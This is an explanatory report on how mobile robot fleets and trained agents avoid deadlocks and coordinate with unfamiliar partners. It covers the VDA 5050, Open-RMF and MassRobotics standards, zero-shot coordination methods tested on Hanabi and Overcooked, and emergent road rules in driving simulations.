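Suppose robot A has to go east through an aisle too narrow for two robots to pass each other, and robot B has to go west through the same aisle. The aisle has two nodes, X near its western end and Y near its eastern end. A is waiting in an open bay west of the aisle, and B is waiting in one east of it.

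| Step | Controller releases the whole aisle to A | Controller releases one node at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A may drive through X and Y to a free spot in the eastern bay. B may not move yet | X and Y are both free, so A may drive to X and B to Y |
| 2 | A drives through and reports that it has left the aisle | A stops at X and B stops at Y |
| 3 | B may drive through Y and X to the western bay | A needs Y and B needs X, so the controller can release neither |
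| 4 | B drives through | Both robots wait |

In the right-hand column, both robots obey VDA 5050 and nothing collides, but they are deadlocked. The controller checked whether the next node was free but not whether the robot could get back out of the aisle. It could have prevented the deadlock by holding back the first node until it could release the whole route to the far bay.

The controller can still send B a new route back to the eastern bay. That works only if B can reverse and the controller has not released the spot behind B to another robot. If the spot has been released, that robot has to move first.

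Releasing the whole aisle is safe but can waste time. If a crossing takes 20 seconds and the robots alternate directions, each occupies the aisle for 20 seconds. If three robots go east together, 5 seconds apart, they all get through in 30 seconds, an average of 10 seconds each, but any robot going west waits longer. A robot that breaks down halfway blocks the aisle for everyone.

VDA 5050 makes the controller responsible for detecting and resolving deadlocks but does not specify which of these policies to use. It leaves the method, along with routing and priority, to whoever writes the controller's software. Two compliant controllers could therefore get very different results from the same robots.

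### Robots that plan their own paths

Version 3.0, which VDA announced in April 2026, is the first to account for robots that navigate freely between nodes. The controller can turn the narrow aisle into a "release zone", which a robot may enter only with permission. The robot sends a request, which the controller grants, queues or rejects. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays out.

A permission can expire or the controller can revoke it, but the controller must treat a revoked permission as valid until the robot confirms the change. Each zone also has a setting that determines whether a robot that loses permission while inside stops, continues or leaves. The default is to stop, which would be a poor choice in a one-lane aisle because the robot would block it. Some robots can't process zones, so the controller still has to guide them node by node.

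### Fleets that negotiate

Changi General Hospital in Singapore had robots from several makers that could not communicate with one another. The hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* (2021) lists the resulting problems, including lifts and routes that only one fleet could use. Open-RMF, a set of open-source programs with early roots in Singapore's hospitals, lets such fleets share space while each maker's software, called a fleet manager, still controls that maker's robots.

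According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from OSRF, the foundation behind the software, makers want this because they often have to guarantee that their systems keep running and may not accept the risk of sharing computers with another company.

Each fleet manager reports its robots' planned routes to a shared traffic schedule and plans around the routes already there. According to OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, if a delay makes two routes clash, the schedule alerts the fleet managers, they exchange proposals, and a "judge" program picks one combination. The company installing the system provides the judge.

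Suppose A and B now belong to different fleets. A is due to enter the aisle at 12:00:00 and B at 12:00:05, and each needs 20 seconds to cross. The times are made up, but the steps match how the software works.

1. A's fleet manager proposes its preferred route, which goes straight through the aisle and then turns across the spot where B is waiting.
2. B's fleet manager cannot find a route that fits, so it rejects the proposal. It also sends a list of routes that B could drive, usually between 10 and 200. In one of them, B stays where it is until A has left the aisle.
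3. A's fleet manager has to accommodate at least one route on the list. It proposes a wider turn around B, which takes 3 seconds longer.
4. B's fleet manager accepts by submitting a route that enters the aisle at 12:00:20, a delay of 15 seconds.
5. The fleet managers also work out the opposite order. B goes first without delay, and A enters at 12:00:25, a delay of 25 seconds.
6. The judge compares total delays of 18 and 25 seconds, picks the first plan and notifies both fleet managers.

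*Class Negotiation*, ROS's documentation for this part of the software, shows that a plan needs every participant's consent and that, in each possible order of precedence, every robot accommodates those before it. Two robots have 2 possible orders, three have 6 and five have 120, so the search can become much harder as the number of robots grows. A fleet manager that cannot find a route can forfeit, and the negotiation continues with other combinations.

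If negotiations keep failing, the robots can end up in a deadlock. OSRF considers a solution practically certain at that point, because the stopped robots' positions don't change while the software plans. But the robots also need room to move. Two robots face to face in an aisle can get out only if at least one can back up.

The standard judge treats all robots as equal and minimises their total delay. A robot carrying an urgent blood sample therefore gets no priority over a floor cleaner unless the installer replaces the judge. Minimising total delay also tends to favour fast robots, since letting a slow one go first makes the others wait longer. The judge can choose only among the proposals it receives, so a maker whose software rarely proposes waiting could shift delays onto other makers' robots.

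Some fleets cannot negotiate a new route. Open-RMF can only pause or resume a "traffic light" fleet, and it can only monitor a "read-only" fleet. OSRF allows at most one read-only fleet in a shared space, because two could block each other and the system could not move either one.

Robots can also conflict when they are sent to the same destination. A user reported such a failure in *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots headed to the same destination*. In *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation*, Open-RMF's developers propose a server that would detect competing destinations and send one robot to a parking spot until its destination is free. They also propose adopting VDA 5050's split between base and horizon so that Open-RMF could act as the central controller for VDA 5050 robots.

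### Sharing positions without a rule

The MassRobotics standard, from a group of mostly American robot makers and users, does much less. It defines how robots share information, but it doesn't define commands and leaves decisions to other software. A robot sends one message identifying itself, with details such as its maker and size, and then status messages with its position, speed and destination. MassRobotics says the group started with information sharing because it was the easiest part to agree on.

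The makers of A and B could both use the messages to detect the coming conflict in the aisle, but the standard would not determine which robot should wait. If both makers programmed their robots to wait for any oncoming robot, neither would enter. Open-RMF's developers would treat robots that offer only these messages as read-only, and two such fleets in one space would exceed Open-RMF's limit.

The messages are still useful for monitoring. *MassRobotics, Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week* (Demaitre and Contreras, 2022) describes a demonstration in which robots from Locus and MiR appeared on one screen, although each used its own internal map. One participant said the three companies involved had set it up in about 20 minutes.

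### Current versions and an ISO standard

| System | Current version | What decides who waits |
|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 | 3.0.0 (March 2026) | The central controller |
| Open-RMF | Separate version numbers for each package | A judge, choosing among plans that all fleets accept |
| MassRobotics | 1.0 (May 2021) | Nothing in the standard |

ROS Index's *rmf_traffic_msgs* lists version 3.0.4 of Open-RMF's traffic messages for Humble, a release of the robot software ROS 2. MassRobotics was already working on version 2.0 of its interoperability standard in 2022, but 1.0 still appears to be the published version.

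The International Organization for Standardization published its own standard, ISO 21423, on 14 October 2026. It covers communication among industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers and equipment such as lifts and automatic doors (ISO, 2026). It excludes navigation requirements, so it probably does not specify which robot enters an aisle first. It also excludes medical uses, which include much of Open-RMF's work in hospitals. Open-RMF's interoperability group still planned to align its work with the draft, according to the meeting notice *Discussion on ISO draft on mobile robot interoperability* (2025).

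### Test events and working sites

VDMA has tested VDA 5050 in public at a series of events called the Mesh-Up. At the first, in Dortmund, six vehicles from different makers shared a test area, according to VDMA. SAFELOG (2023), one of nine robot makers that took part in the 2023 event, reports that software from KINEXON controlled the robots on one day and software from Siemens on the next. This was a harder test, because changing the controller helps to show that the robots follow a common interface and do not just work with one company's software.

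In 2024, eight manufacturers and a research institution ran their robots under a controller from SYNAOS, according to SAFELOG (2024). Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* (2024) describes eight robots moving goods smoothly around a 500-square-metre course. These events show that the messages work with robots from different makers. They are weaker evidence about deadlocks, because rare conflicts are unlikely to occur in a short demonstration on a prepared course.

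At the Wildeboer factory, one controller runs six Jungheinrich vehicles and a SOTO robot across 60,000 square metres. Kollmorgen, which supplied the vehicle software, credits the system with higher throughput. However, traffic may not be very dense with seven robots on a site that large.

Published evidence of Open-RMF's use in the field is also limited. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022) reports that a robot carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. The team controlled two different robots through Open-RMF, but only in a test environment. They also found that the software had no way to make a robot wait somewhere safe until a crowded corridor cleared.

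Changi General Hospital's *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare* describes a robot at the hospital that pauses at a lift to let another maker's robot out. A shared rule should settle encounters like this, but one example isn't enough to establish a failure rate.

### The price of one dispatcher

An owner with authority over every robot still has to decide who is responsible when one firm's controller sends another firm's robot into a blocked aisle. VDA 5050 leaves that to the parties. It covers only messages between a controller and its robots, so if two tenants in one hall each run their own controller, the controllers need some other way to agree on who uses the aisle.

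The dispatcher and its robots also need a common map or a reliable way to convert between maps. The Tartu team had to align the robot's map with the hospital's floor plan, and warns that maps of large areas tend to be skewed. If a robot's estimated position is a metre off, it may report that it has left an aisle while its back end is still inside, and the controller may release the aisle to another robot.

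If the controller fails, the whole site soon stops. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second with 10 metres of released route reaches the end of it in about 7 seconds. Longer releases would keep robots moving through a brief network fault, but they would also keep other robots off more of the floor. Under Open-RMF, fleet managers could presumably keep their robots moving if the shared schedule failed, but they would lose the warnings about conflicts with other fleets.

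The dispatcher also cannot direct a robot that has not joined. If a contractor's cleaning machine stands in the aisle, the controller may send A in because its records show the aisle as empty. A's own sensors should prevent a crash, but the two machines may then block each other. OSRF expects deadlocks whenever a fleet without any connection shares space with the others. Open-RMF's developers warn that some deadlocks may be unavoidable even with a one-way connection, where their system can monitor a VDA 5050 fleet's traffic but that fleet's controller receives nothing back.

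A buyer can reduce the problem by making participation in a shared traffic system a condition of purchase. Changi General Hospital's procurement terms require robots to reach at least "Medium" compliance with its system, measured by the information they provide and the commands they accept. The terms cover robots the hospital buys, but not a delivery robot that comes in from the street.

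## Trained agents that meet a partner they have never played

A visiting robot may have learned to give way by trial and error in simulation. Such agents commonly train by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies change together, so any habit that works among them can survive, even if no outsider would understand it.

Training by self-play does little harm in two-player chess, Go or poker. One player's gain is the other's loss, and all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so a strategy that holds up against a copy also holds up against a stranger. But when both players want the same outcome, their strategies have to match. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that robots that learn in separate self-play runs whether to swerve left or right would crash half the time.

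Researchers measure how well agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs or developers. The goal is zero-shot coordination, or working well with a partner never met in training, without time to adapt.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. They cannot communicate, and the levers have no names or positions that both players know.

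Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, since any of them beats 0.9. Two separately trained agents choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that a stranger can identify from the payoffs, and if both players choose it they earn 0.9 every time. It is a focal point, like Grand Central Station for Schelling's subjects, but it stands out because of the game's structure instead of a shared culture.

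The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. Against a partner from ordinary self-play, it earns nothing.

### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes what the agents try to maximise in training:

- Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂).
- Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ.

Here *J* is the expected score, and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, or rules for choosing actions. Each φ is a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can swap any of the nine equal levers, so a policy of always pulling the same one matches the partner's choice only one time in nine. No symmetry can move the 0.9 lever, because its payoff is different, so always pulling it still scores 0.9.

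In practice, an ordinary self-play algorithm trains each player in its own randomly relabelled version of the game. The developer has to know the game's symmetries in advance.

### Hanabi

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours and cards numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards but sees only the partner's. Together they try to play each colour in order, for up to 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a shared token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

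Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used colour swaps as the symmetries. They trained 12 agents with each version of SAD, a leading self-play method at the time.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

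Ordinary SAD agents had learned private codes. In one pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed codes that depended on a particular colour and barely lowered self-play scores. But the extra task, in which agents predicted whether a card was playable, helped more on its own than Other-Play did. That task was designed specifically for Hanabi, so it may not transfer to other games.

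In a small test, Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, and the averages include points earned before those losses. The Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 same-deck comparisons and tied in two.

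### When shuffling leaves a tie

Treutlein and colleagues show that Other-Play's objective can have several incompatible best answers, contrary to an assumption in the original argument for the method. In their two-round game, each player pulls one of two levers each round. Players earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

Other-Play makes both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Each plan earns an average of 0.5 when both players follow it. If one player repeats and the other switches, the average is −0.5, because they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first. Relabelling the levers does not help, since "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing under any labels. Both plans appeared across separate training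 runs.

Hanabi has similar ties. The convention "any colour hint means play your fifth card" treats all colours alike, so it still works when the colours are shuffled, and Hu and colleagues found an agent that used it. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain much of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for agents trained using SAD with Other-Play.

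The repaired method adds a tie-break. Each developer trains several policies, scores them with the same fixed function and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function was a neural network with random weights, generated from a shared seed. When each developer chose from up to 32 policies, cross-play scores came close to the best possible in two small games.

But developers who share a random seed have already coordinated, and the method was supposed to make that unnecessary. The collision avoidance system on airliners also breaks ties arbitrarily, using the aircraft's address, and this works because regulators impose the rule on everyone. Treutlein and colleagues accept that an authority could also impose a tie-break on trained agents. Where there is no authority, they propose that developers may share general ideas for a learning method but not seeds, parameters or code. They concede that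 the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

A shared preference for simplicity could settle the two-round game in favour of "repeat", but it would not help in every game. Treutlein and colleagues give another example in which the best policies under Other-Play make one particular player switch levers after a failed match. They would prefer both players to choose at random again, but no tie-break can select that policy because Other-Play never produces it.

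*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) widens the set of symmetries. Its method learns, from play alone, relabellings that preserve a policy's expected score, so the developer does not need to list them. Using these in Other-Play clearly improved cross-play, but the method covers only one-to-one swaps of actions and observations, and its success depends heavily on the policies it learns from.

### Taking hints literally

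In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green always means the card is green. If the players have agreed to point out colours only for playable cards, the hint also means "play it". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains agents to use the literal information in a hint without inventing conventions that give it a further meaning.

Their method makes different assumptions about the past and the future. It interprets every past move as if a fixed policy π₀ had made it, but assumes that all players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of an action *a* after a history *h* is:

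*Q*(*a* | *h*) = average of [reward now + future score under π₁]

The average covers the situations that could have led to *h* if everyone had followed π₀. When π₀ plays at random, a partner can infer from a green hint only that the card is green, because a random player has no reason for choosing one hint over another.

A small game shows why the assumption about future moves has to be different. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a barrier hides from Bob. She can switch on a light at no penalty, remove the barrier for a 5-point penalty, or quit for 1 point. Bob can guess the animal or quit for half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 10.

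Self-play agents learn to signal with the light, but in about half the runs "on" means cat, and in the other half it means dog. Pairs from separate runs therefore score either 10 or −10. If Alice expected Bob to guess at random, she would quit. Off-Belief Learning trains her to assume that Bob will use what he sees, so she removes the barrier and earns 5 with any partner trained the same way.

Developers can repeat the process, using each level's policy as π₀ for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that past moves came from a sensible player who took hints literally, so it can infer more from those moves. In Hanabi, level 1 scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play without any private code. Level 4 scored 24.10 and 23.76. When paired with a bot that imitated human players, level 4 scored 16.76, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

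Hu and colleagues prove that Off-Belief Learning produces only one policy π₁ from a given starting policy π₀, which avoids the ties that occur in Other-Play. Developers still need to choose the same π₀ and stop at compatible levels. The proof covers only games in which players take turns. In a one-round game with simultaneous moves, such as the lever game, Off-Belief Learning is identical to self-play and fails in the same way.

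A developer can convert simultaneous moves into turns by having one player choose first in secret, but the result may depend on which player goes first. This would not help in the lever game, because the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random and would find all nine levers that pay 1 equally attractive.

### Adding randomness during training

A much simpler change worked even better in Hanabi. Many learning programs give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, called an entropy bonus. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave this bonus much more weight than usual. After training, the agent always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability.

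They explain the effect with a game that has three options. Two players earn 2 if both choose the first option or both choose the second, but lose 2 if they choose one of each. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. Against a partner who chooses at random, the first option earns an average of (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or one third of a point, while the third earns 1. A large bonus keeps both players close to random, so they learn to prefer the third option. With a small bonus, they settle on the first or the second, and players from separate runs can settle on different options and lose 2 when paired.

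Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the learning process reaches the same policy from any starting point. In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

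The method fails when the best shared policy needs precise play. If removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game carries a penalty of 8, a large bonus makes Bob too unreliable for the removal to be worthwhile, so Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

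Most of these cross-play scores come from separate runs of one program, whereas rival firms would each write their own. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that matters with 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, which used different network designs and training settings. The team discarded 11 that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that network design and training settings matter little for Other-Play in Yokai. But one team chose all the variations, so the test does not cover two firms that interpret the same idea differently.

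### Learning the convention already in force

Where a group already has a convention, a newcomer can learn it instead of reasoning about what a stranger would do. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the newcomer a few observations of the group's behaviour. Its training then maximises:

expected reward in self-play + λ × sum of log π(*a* | *s*)

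The sum covers the observed examples, each a situation *s* and the action *a* that someone took in it. It is higher when the agent's own policy is more likely to take the same actions. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

In their traffic game, ten agents move around a grid towards goals and see only what is near them. An agent earns 1 point for each goal it reaches and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The collision penalty grew gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes, because otherwise the agents could learn never to move.

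Across 20 training runs, some groups of agents came to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from a group with one convention earned less reward when it joined nine agents with the other. With 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, the new method reliably guided a newcomer to the group's convention, and the newcomer's reward approached that of agents trained together. An agent that only imitated the same 20 observations drove badly.

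A few examples can be enough because self-play teaches the agent to drive, and the examples only have to show which side to use. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains in game theory terms that the examples enlarge the convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training reaches that convention.

The method also worked with many more possible conventions. In a second game, a speaker chose from 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are at least 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and agents trained separately did poorly when paired. A newcomer needed relatively few observations to learn the existing code. Imitation alone worked for the speaker, which only had to match landmarks to symbols, but failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn to move.

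In a third game, two agents could gather plants worth 1 each or catch a stag together for 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting is useless while the partner is still bad at it. A newcomer given a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt too. Such observations can therefore lead an agent to a better convention than it would find through self-play.

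All three experiments relied on an existing group with a stable convention. The rival robotaxis that met head-on in Austin may have had no such convention to copy. Observations of human drivers could help, but only if those drivers handle the same situation consistently and the robotaxi makers copy the same group of drivers.

### Unknown teammates

Both approaches address part of a wider problem, which *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) calls ad hoc teamwork. An agent must work with unfamiliar teammates of many types without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Teams usually rely on practice together, a common protocol or what Stone calls a "locker room agreement" in the slides for that paper.

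In ad hoc teamwork, the other agents may not have prepared for a stranger. The newcomer therefore needs the best response to its actual teammates, whereas Other-Play assumes that the partner has also trained to meet strangers. In the lever game, an ad hoc player who expects partners from ordinary self-play should choose one of the nine levers, which scores 0.11 on average. If it can watch its partner over several rounds, it can do better by copying the partner's choice.

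Training with many different partners can prepare an agent for unknown teammates, but it takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to know which partners to include. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) instead trained one policy in many settings. It used Overcooked, a game in which players run a kitchen together, and a generator that can produce more than 10¹⁷ kitchen layouts. The policy did better in cross-play than policies trained with varied partners, and it cooperated better with human players. A plausible reason is that a private convention that depends on one kitchen's layout is of little use in another.

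### Where scores stand in late 2026

Language models that write programs now lead on the hardest of these tests. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a policy as code. They told it to write a policy that would work with independently made partners, but it could test its code only in self-play. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

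In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game, these programs had higher cross-play scores than four earlier training methods on all six layouts. On one layout where players must establish a convention during the game, the best earlier method scored 23 and Claude Fable 5.1's program scored 218. In Yokai with nine cards and imperfect memory, Fable's programs scored 6.9 in cross-play and GPT-6 Astra's scored 6.5. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

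Programs written by different models also worked together. In both games, every pairing of models had a higher cross-play score than the best earlier method, and Astra and Fable generally did best together. This test is closer to a meeting between two developers' agents than most earlier tests, though one team wrote all the instructions.

Chirra and colleagues used two kinds of outside partner in their Hanabi tests. The first were bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which imitate people and were trained on more than 147,000 games between humans. The second was the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-group conventions, a written set that many human players agree on before a game.

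| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable's code, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's code, H-group conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

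In the first row, agents with the large entropy bonus played almost perfectly with partners from other runs, but scored less than half as much with the human-like bots and even less with the Will-Hanabi bot. High cross-play within one method shows that its runs reach the same convention, but it can reveal little about how well the agents play with outsiders, who may use a different one.

Giving Fable the written conventions greatly improved its score with the bot that follows them but slightly lowered its score with the human-like bots. Learning one group's rules may therefore make an agent a worse partner for another group.

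The method in the last row combines self-play with imitation, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich did. While the neural network trained with itself, a second term in its objective rewarded it for matching the actions of Astra's program, which followed the H-group conventions. The network learned these conventions without losing much of its self-play score. When paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, it scored higher than the 21.05 that the bot scored with itself.

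The models may also have already known something about the games. Both Claude models in the study could name all six Overcooked V2 layouts, but Astra could not name any, and its programs still had higher cross-play scores than the earlier methods. The programs also coordinated well on two new layouts. A broader kind of shared knowledge is harder to rule out, because different models learn from similar human writing and may therefore have similar ideas of what stands out, as Schelling's subjects did.

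That background is not always enough. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that when language models chose moves directly in the cat-and-dog game, some picked opposite meanings for the light and treated their own choice as the natural one. Weaker models also wrote programs that scored lower in cross-play, so a capable coding agent could still meet a partner that coordinates poorly. Chirra and colleagues caution that success with simulated partners does not establish safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

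## Do road rules emerge when driving agents are trained together?

Engineers can write road rules in advance or let driving agents work them out through experience. The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied both approaches. Their *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995) proposed "social laws", limits on behaviour that designers choose in advance so that agents written by many programmers can share a space. In one example, every robot on a grid follows a fixed one-way route. The robots never collide, but one may have to cross much of the grid to reach a nearby square. A useful law must leave agents enough freedom to reach their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law automatically is computationally hard in general.

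Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) studied rules that nobody designs in *On the emergence of social conventions*. In their model, each agent adds up what each option has earned it in recent meetings and switches if the other option has earned more. In simple coordination games, a population of such agents eventually settles on one option and stays with it.

### How a population tips to one side of the road

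Suppose 100 cars meet in random pairs, and each keeps either left or right. When two cars meet, they gain 1 point each if they keep to the same side and lose 1 each if they don't. At the start, 55 keep right and 45 keep left. A car keeping right gains 0.09 points per meeting on average, and a car keeping left loses 0.11. Many of the cars keeping left soon have a negative total for that side and a total of zero for the right, which they have not tried, so they start to switch. Once ten have switched, a car keeping right gains 0.29 points per meeting on average and a car keeping left loses 0.31, so the rest have a stronger reason to switch.

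If 55 cars had kept left at the start, the population would probably have settled on keeping left. With an even split, the outcome depends on which cars happen to meet.

Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) explains why identical populations can end up with different rules. In the model, each driver looks at a random sample of recent meetings and chooses the side that would have done best in them. If two drivers on different sides each copied the other's last choice instead, they would swap sides forever. Because drivers see different samples, chance eventually produces a run of meetings in which everyone chooses the same side. After that, every sample shows only that side, and nobody has a reason to change. Another population with the same payoffs can settle on the other side because its drivers happen to see different samples.

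Young also lets drivers make occasional mistakes, which can undo a convention. Suppose each driver samples ten meetings and errs 1% of the time. The other side of the road looks better only if the sample contains at least six mistakes, and the chance of six in a row is one in a trillion. A population can therefore keep a convention for a very long time even if the alternative is just as good.

Separate training runs resemble Young's separate populations. Zschache (2017), simulating a different kind of learner, found that the network of who meets whom also affects whether a population can establish a convention. If rival companies train their cars separately, those cars never meet in training.

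### Lanes and traffic lights without instructions

In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated cars would discover familiar road rules. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. It also lost a little for jerky control and for each moment it spent far from its goal. The reward had no terms for lanes, signals or right of way.

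Each car had a simulated laser scanner that measured distances in many directions. The researchers added noise by deleting a share of the readings at random. Some crossings had traffic signals, but each car received the signal only as a number (0, 0.5 or 1) and had to learn how to respond.

| Behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|
| Obeying signals | Cars obeyed more often when training included more cars or noisier sensors |
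| Keeping to lanes | Lanes were clearest when the scanner lost 25% or 50% of its readings. At 75%, training worked poorly |
| First come, first served | The car that arrived first at a crossing also left first about 85% of the time |
| Safe following distance | Cars kept it 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for recorded human drivers |
| Fast lanes | Faster cars moved to the right and slower ones to the left |

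Noisy perception and dense traffic mattered most. A car alone at a crossing has no use for a signal, and one that can see everything can often cross safely on red. A car that cannot see well can use the signal to learn something about the other cars that its scanner may miss. Density also affected lanes. When there were few cars, they circled the middle of the crossing as if it were a roundabout, but eight cars formed two lanes on the right-hand side of the road.

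The figure for first come, first served is weaker evidence of a rule than it appears, because a car that arrives first will often leave first anyway. But the figure rose during training, so the cars probably learned some of this behaviour.

All the cars in a run used the same neural network, and the tests paired them only with copies. Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained policy to work out which number it treated as red, yellow or green, so cars from different runs might interpret the same signal differently. If one run learns to go on 0 and stop on 1, and another learns the opposite, a car from the first run facing 0 and a car from the second facing 1 would both enter the crossing. Human drivers would also find some of these rules surprising, because the fast lanes are on the opposite side from those on most roads where people drive on the right.

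### Learners that want different things

Rival companies do not share a network and may prefer different rules. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied this situation in a berry-growing game with 24 agents, each with its own network. The agents could plant and eat berries of five colours, and each earned 2 points for its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of the field was the same colour, so every agent would do better if they all planted one colour. As with the two cars on the narrow street, all the agents stood to gain from coordinating, but their preferences about how to do it differed slightly.

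In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and three smaller groups of 5, 4 and 4 each preferred another colour. At first every group planted its preferred colour, but two of the smaller groups later learned to plant red. The agents did not reason about what the others expected, so habits learned from rewards were enough to produce a convention that some of them liked less.

When four groups were the same size, they kept replanting one another's berries and earned little. Even when all 24 agents liked the same colour, they stopped planting it once it covered about 58% of the field, because each did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. When the field started out entirely yellow, agents that all preferred red made little effort to change it, so a convention could persist even when no agent preferred it.

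These agents were more like the products of rival makers than copies of one network, but they trained together in every episode. Köster and colleagues did not mix agents from different training runs. The largest robotaxi fleet in a city might set the local rule in a similar way, but only if the other fleets' software could learn from encounters with its cars.

### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

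In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained driving agents on a far larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, the run would cost under $8,000.

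Gigaflow used no human driving data, but its reward included some road rules. Cars were penalised for running red lights and stop signs and got a bonus for staying in the middle of a lane. Without a direct reward for it, they also learned to take turns where two lanes merged, negotiate roundabouts and crossings without signals, and sometimes clear a gridlock.

One network controlled every road user, but its settings varied from one to another. Some cars gave more weight to avoiding collisions, some were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. A car could not see the others' settings or destinations, so it had to cope with many styles of driving. This variety makes it harder for the cars to rely on one narrow set of private conventions, although they all learned from the same experience.

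The team then tested the driver on three standard benchmarks without further training, and in a long run with copies of itself. On each benchmark, it beat the best earlier systems, which had been built for that benchmark.

| Test | Who drove the other cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Hand-written rules, including lane changes | A third of all infractions were gridlocks that CARLA's own traffic caused |
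| nuPlan | A formula for speed, along the middle of the lane | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, none of which the team blamed on its driver |
| Waymax | A formula for speed, along the paths of recorded drivers | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, of which the team judged five avoidable and its driver's fault |
| Long run | 49 copies of the same driver | 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents |

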